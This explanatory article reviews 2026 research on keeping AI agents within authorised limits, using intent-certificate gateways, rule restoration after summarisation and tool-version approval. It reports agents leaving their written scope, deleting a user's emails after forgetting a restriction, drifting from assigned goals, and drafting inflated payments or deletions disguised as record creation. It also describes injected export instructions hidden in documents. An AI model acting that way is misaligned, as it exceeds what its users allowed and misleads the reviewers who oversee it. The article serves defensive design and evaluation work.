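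Instructions work worst when the agent can't reach its goal without breaking them. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security-testing tasks whose goals lay outside a written scope, and the models went outside that scope in 13 to 66 per cent of runs. Caldwell and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound, since most jobs can be done in some permitted way. The invoice agent could still face such a conflict if, for example, it were told to settle a dispute by Friday without paying anything and the supplier would accept only payment.

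### Instructions that drop out of a long history

An agent can also lose an instruction when software summarises its history to save space, as software for long-running agents regularly does. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether rules survive this. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history available, no model broke it. After a summary, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs on average. The rate was zero when the summary had kept the rule and 38 per cent when it had dropped it. The agent that deleted hundreds of a safety researcher's emails in February 2026 had lost her restriction in the same way.

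Rules in the system message (the operator's standing instructions, which agent software often does not summarize) survived intact, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rules came as a user's instruction, by 45 as a memory entry and by 33 as the output of a tool. Violations also rose far more for company-specific rules than for ones that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing someone's social security number. This is a problem for limits on purpose, because a model would not learn from its training that a particular agent is only for matching invoices. Chen copied the rule back in after every summary, which took about 47 tokens (word fragments), and violations returned to zero. This remedy is simple, at least when someone has already written the rule down.

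Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, came closer to testing reuse. In their example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to continue with the inbox without repeating the rule. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4 per cent of such runs. The rate was about 1 per cent when the user restated the rule or the history was short. Four other large models broke unrepeated rules in 9 to 10 per cent of the long runs. The researchers then added software that stored each rule, restored it when the task resumed and checked every action before it took effect. With this software, they saw no violations by GPT-5.5 that restating the rule would have prevented.

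### Keeping to an assigned goal

Researchers have also tested whether agents keep pursuing the goal they started with. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. News articles and emails from stakeholders then encouraged the agent to pursue profit, without telling it to change its goal. The drift score measures how far the share of the budget invested in suitable stocks fell compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.2.

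All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply told them to maximise profit and they faced pressure to lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. More forceful wording reduced drift significantly. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated it mostly with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 steps, except in the older GPT-4o-mini. They then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, gave its history to other models, and had them take over. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A company does something similar when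 it replaces the model behind a working agent but keeps the agent's memory, so switching to a better model may not stop drift that has already begun.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system message after 15 steps, which resembles giving a running agent a new job. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, but a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched.

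*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents tended to break their constraints more often over time, particularly under pressure. Passing a compliance check is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave months later. Even an agent that kept to its goals perfectly would hold any permissions left over from earlier jobs.

### How an intent certificate works

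Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, put the limit outside the model. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools, and handles each request in five steps:

1. **Trusted request.** The gateway bases its decision only on a message from an authenticated user. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory can inform the work, but they can't add to what the request authorises.
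2. **Certificate.** Fixed rules, a language model or a combination of the two sort the request into classes such as read, summarise, create, delete or export. They also extract limits on which records the agent may touch and what effects it may have. The certificate records these along with the user's identity, a confidence score and an expiry time.
3. **Tool list.** The gateway starts with the tools that the agent's standing permissions allow and removes any that the certificate doesn't justify. The model sees only what remains.
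4. **Check.** When the agent proposes an action, the gateway compares the tool, the details of the call and its likely effect with the certificate. It may then refuse the action, ask the user to clarify, save a draft for a person to review, or carry the action out.
5. **Expiry.** After the certificate expires, it can't authorise new calls. One of the paper's examples lasts five minutes.

Suppose an agent's standing permissions let it read and export records, and a user asks it to show the current period's records and summarise any anomalies. The certificate permits reading and summarising only that period's records, and rules out exports and changes. The export tool no longer appears in the agent's tool list. If a document contains an instruction to export everything and the agent calls the export tool by name, the gateway blocks the call. The gateway would also block an attempt to read last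 year's records because those dates fall outside the certificate, even though the reading tool is still visible.

Some requests need more than one certificate. If the user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete whichever one the user approves, the first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. The gateway issues another for the deletion once the user has picked a record, so the agent has no permission to delete anything while it searches.

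A request can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. Let $S$ be the set of tools that the standing permissions allow and $C$ the set that the certificate justifies. The agent sees

$$S \cap C \subseteq S.$$

This is attenuation applied to a request. A wrong certificate can leave the agent with tools the request doesn't need, but only tools the company has already granted. By October the invoice agent's $S$ includes payments, so a wrong certificate could leave payments available. Zhu and Wang can guarantee that the agent stays within its standing permissions if every call passes through the gateway. To guarantee that it stays within the user's request, they also have to assume that the certificate is accurate and that the gateway never underestimates an action's effects.

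The prototype's certificates expire at a set time. Ending them when the task is complete would matter most for preventing leftover authority, but that feature is still listed for a production version.

### Safe results, but little finished work

Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks through the gateway, of which 102 were ordinary requests and 74 involved an attack or an ambiguity. In the main comparison they wrote the certificates themselves, so they were testing whether the gateway enforces a correct certificate. Without certificates, each of the 74 tasks either left an unjustified high-risk tool in view or let an unjustified action reach a draft. With certificates, none did, and the average tool list shrank by 76 per cent. No unsafe action took effect in either condition, because the underlying system already held risky actions for review. The test therefore shows that the filter works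 as designed, but not how much harm it prevents.

Zhu and Wang then ran 306 end-to-end trials, in which three open-weight models interpreted the requests and chose the actions. Each model attempted 34 tasks three times. No unsafe action was completed in the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguity, but the gateway accepted 40 drafts that went beyond the user's request. This happened in 9 to 27 per cent of these trials, depending on the model. In 24 of the drafts the agent had inflated an amount, and in the other 16 a deletion had passed as the creation of a record. Zhu and Wang count such drafts as "unsafe accepted authority" because each one stays in the system and a hurried reviewer could approve it.

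The system also completed no tasks in the 108 ordinary trials. In 36 of them the agent produced a draft for a person to review, and 67 failed because the agent made a malformed call. Stronger models would probably make fewer of those mistakes.

Zhu and Wang went back over the recorded trials to see whether stricter checks would have caught the unsafe drafts.

| Check applied to the recorded trials | Unsafe drafts, out of 198 trials | Useful drafts, out of 108 trials |
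|---|---|---|
| Certificates as the models wrote them | 40 | 36 |
| Stricter check of the certificate's limits | 15 | 15 |
| Stricter check, with limits converted to a standard form | 0 | 15 |

Removing every unsafe draft would also have removed 21 of the 36 useful ones. The figure of zero unsafe drafts is also optimistic, because the researchers wrote the stricter rules after seeing these failures and did not run the models again. They also did not run the same models without certificates. The underlying system saves risky actions as drafts anyway, which may largely explain why no unsafe actions were completed.

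### When the certificate misreads the request

Software has to interpret a request written in ordinary language before the gateway can enforce anything, and most of the difficulty is in this step. In a separate test of 55 requests, the three models identified the right class of action, such as reading, 73 to 85 per cent of the time, but correctly identified the limits on which records the request covered only 18 to 58 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that was best at these limits, also marked 86 per cent of high-risk requests as safe to carry out immediately. The gateway therefore treats the model's certificate as advice and applies its own rules to high-risk tools.

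Better models should make fewer of these errors, but some requests have no single correct reading. If an accounts manager writes "sort out the dispute over this invoice", she may want the agent to propose a settlement, or she may expect it to pay. A narrow certificate would leave out payment, so the gateway might have to ask her. A broad one would include payment, and the rule against widening wouldn't prevent this because the agent already has that permission. Asking is sensible before a payment, but if the gateway asked about every email, staff would soon agree without reading the question.

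### Other ways to derive permissions from a task

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), describes several systems that start from other information. Conseca derives a policy from context designated as trusted. DRIFT sets out a sequence of function calls with limits on their parameters, and can revise both during the work. MiniScope selects the permissions needed for the agent's proposed plan.

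These designs would differ most when a job requires something unexpected. Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a delivery note, and the agent now needs warehouse records. A fixed policy would block it. A system that can revise its limits could let it continue, but the revision would be based on a note from the supplier, who has an interest in the result. Progent, another system in the survey, requires approval before a policy expands. Zhou and Zhang explain why this matters by distinguishing evidence from authority. If a user has allowed an agent to send a report to a partner's contact, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. But if a document contains a request to copy in Bob, he would be a new recipient, and only someone entitled to extend the grant can approve adding him.

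Deriving permissions from a plan has a different weakness, because the plan may need more access than the task does. The agent could settle a price dispute by reading one purchase order, or by searching the whole contracts archive. If it plans to search the archive, a system that grants exactly what the plan requires will grant the archive. Zhou and Zhang propose looking first for a plan $\pi$ that does the job well enough and whose required permissions $A(\pi)$ fit within the existing grant $G$:

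$$A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

The system would ask for more access only if there were no such plan. This would help with the invoice agent only if $G$ were small, because the agent's October permissions already include the archive.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which users grant detailed permissions, such as permission to create calendar events on 15 October 2026 but not to read or change any others. The system works out which permissions each call needs and blocks the call if the user hasn't granted them. It doesn't interpret the task, so it can't misread the request, but users have to choose the permissions themselves. They might do this carefully for a payment, but for dozens of small jobs a day they would probably grant access to the whole calendar.

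### Approving one version of a tool

A certificate or permission may name a tool that has changed since someone approved it. One solution is to approve only a particular version. In ETDI, another design that Zhou and Zhang describe, the tool's provider signs a definition with a version number, which identifies the tool and declares the permissions it requires. A company's approval can refer to that number. Before each call, the gateway compares the approved version with the current one. If they differ, it holds the call until someone approves the new definition.

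Suppose the payment tool that the invoice agent gained in July could pay only into bank accounts already on file. In September its provider releases a version that also accepts new account numbers. The tool's name stays the same, and an ordinary permission would cover both versions. An approval tied to the July version would not cover the September one, so someone at the company would have to decide whether the agent should be able to pay new accounts. In Zhu and Wang's full design, certificates similarly become invalid when the registry of tools changes, but their prototype does not include this rule.

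A signature identifies who published a tool's definition but doesn't verify what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. The version check still passes if the operator changes the server but not the definition. They also suggest comparing the tool's code, its developer's specifications and its network traffic between versions, although a company often can't inspect an outside service's code.

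Strict version checks could also produce many approval requests for spelling corrections and bug fixes, and staff would probably start to approve them without checking. Requiring fresh approval only when the new definition declares additional effects would be more practical. The company would then depend more on an honest and complete definition, so it may be worth reviewing every version of payment tools.

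### Short tests and months of reuse

These experiments compress long use into a short test. Shen and colleagues fill the gap between two tasks with unrelated dialogue, and the investment simulations cover years of trading in a few dozen steps. The tests show that an agent can lose a rule or inherit another model's habits, but they can't show how often this happens in real use. The researchers built every task so that a violation was possible, while a real agent might go weeks without such a task.

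Even so, a low rate per task can matter over several months. Shen and colleagues prove that if the chance of a violation never falls below some fixed level, an agent that keeps meeting such opportunities will eventually commit one. Suppose the invoice agent returns to an old task once a week, with a 2 per cent chance each time of breaking a forgotten rule. Over 26 weeks, the chance of at least one violation is

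$$1 - 0.98^{26} \approx 41\%.$$

The tests also leave out most of what causes authorization drift, such as a colleague adding a tool or a manager leaving without explaining what the agent was for. Zhu and Wang had no real operators, and the people who wrote the tasks also decided what each request justified. A good result on such tasks is a reason to try a system in an office, but the company would still have to find out whether its staff's requests are clear enough to make certificates from.

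### Work that no request describes

Certificates suit an agent that waits for requests. The invoice agent's original job starts instead when an invoice arrives from a supplier, whose messages can't authorise anything under Zhu and Wang's rules. The company would have to base the certificate on a standing instruction, such as "match every new invoice". That instruction might stay in force for years, and someone would have to remember to withdraw it when another system took over the matching.

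A narrow request can also fall outside the agent's purpose. If the head of purchasing asks for a ranking of suppliers' account managers by how easily they give way, an accurate certificate would allow the agent to read and summarise correspondence. Every call would pass, although the company probably has no right to use the correspondence in this way. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the data satisfy a privacy purpose. To stop the ranking, the company would have to add its own restriction to the standing permissions, which no request could override.

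Certificates also do not remove old permissions. They hide the payment tool while the agent summarises records, which reduces the chance of misuse, but the tool becomes available again at the next request that seems to need it. Someone who stole the agent's credential could also bypass the certificates if any service accepted that credential on requests that had not passed through the gateway.

The certificates could still help with access reviews. Stored certificates would let a reviewer see which requests each permission had served, information that a record of the permissions an agent has used doesn't include. The reviewer would then have to decide whether those requests belonged to a job the company meant to give the agent.
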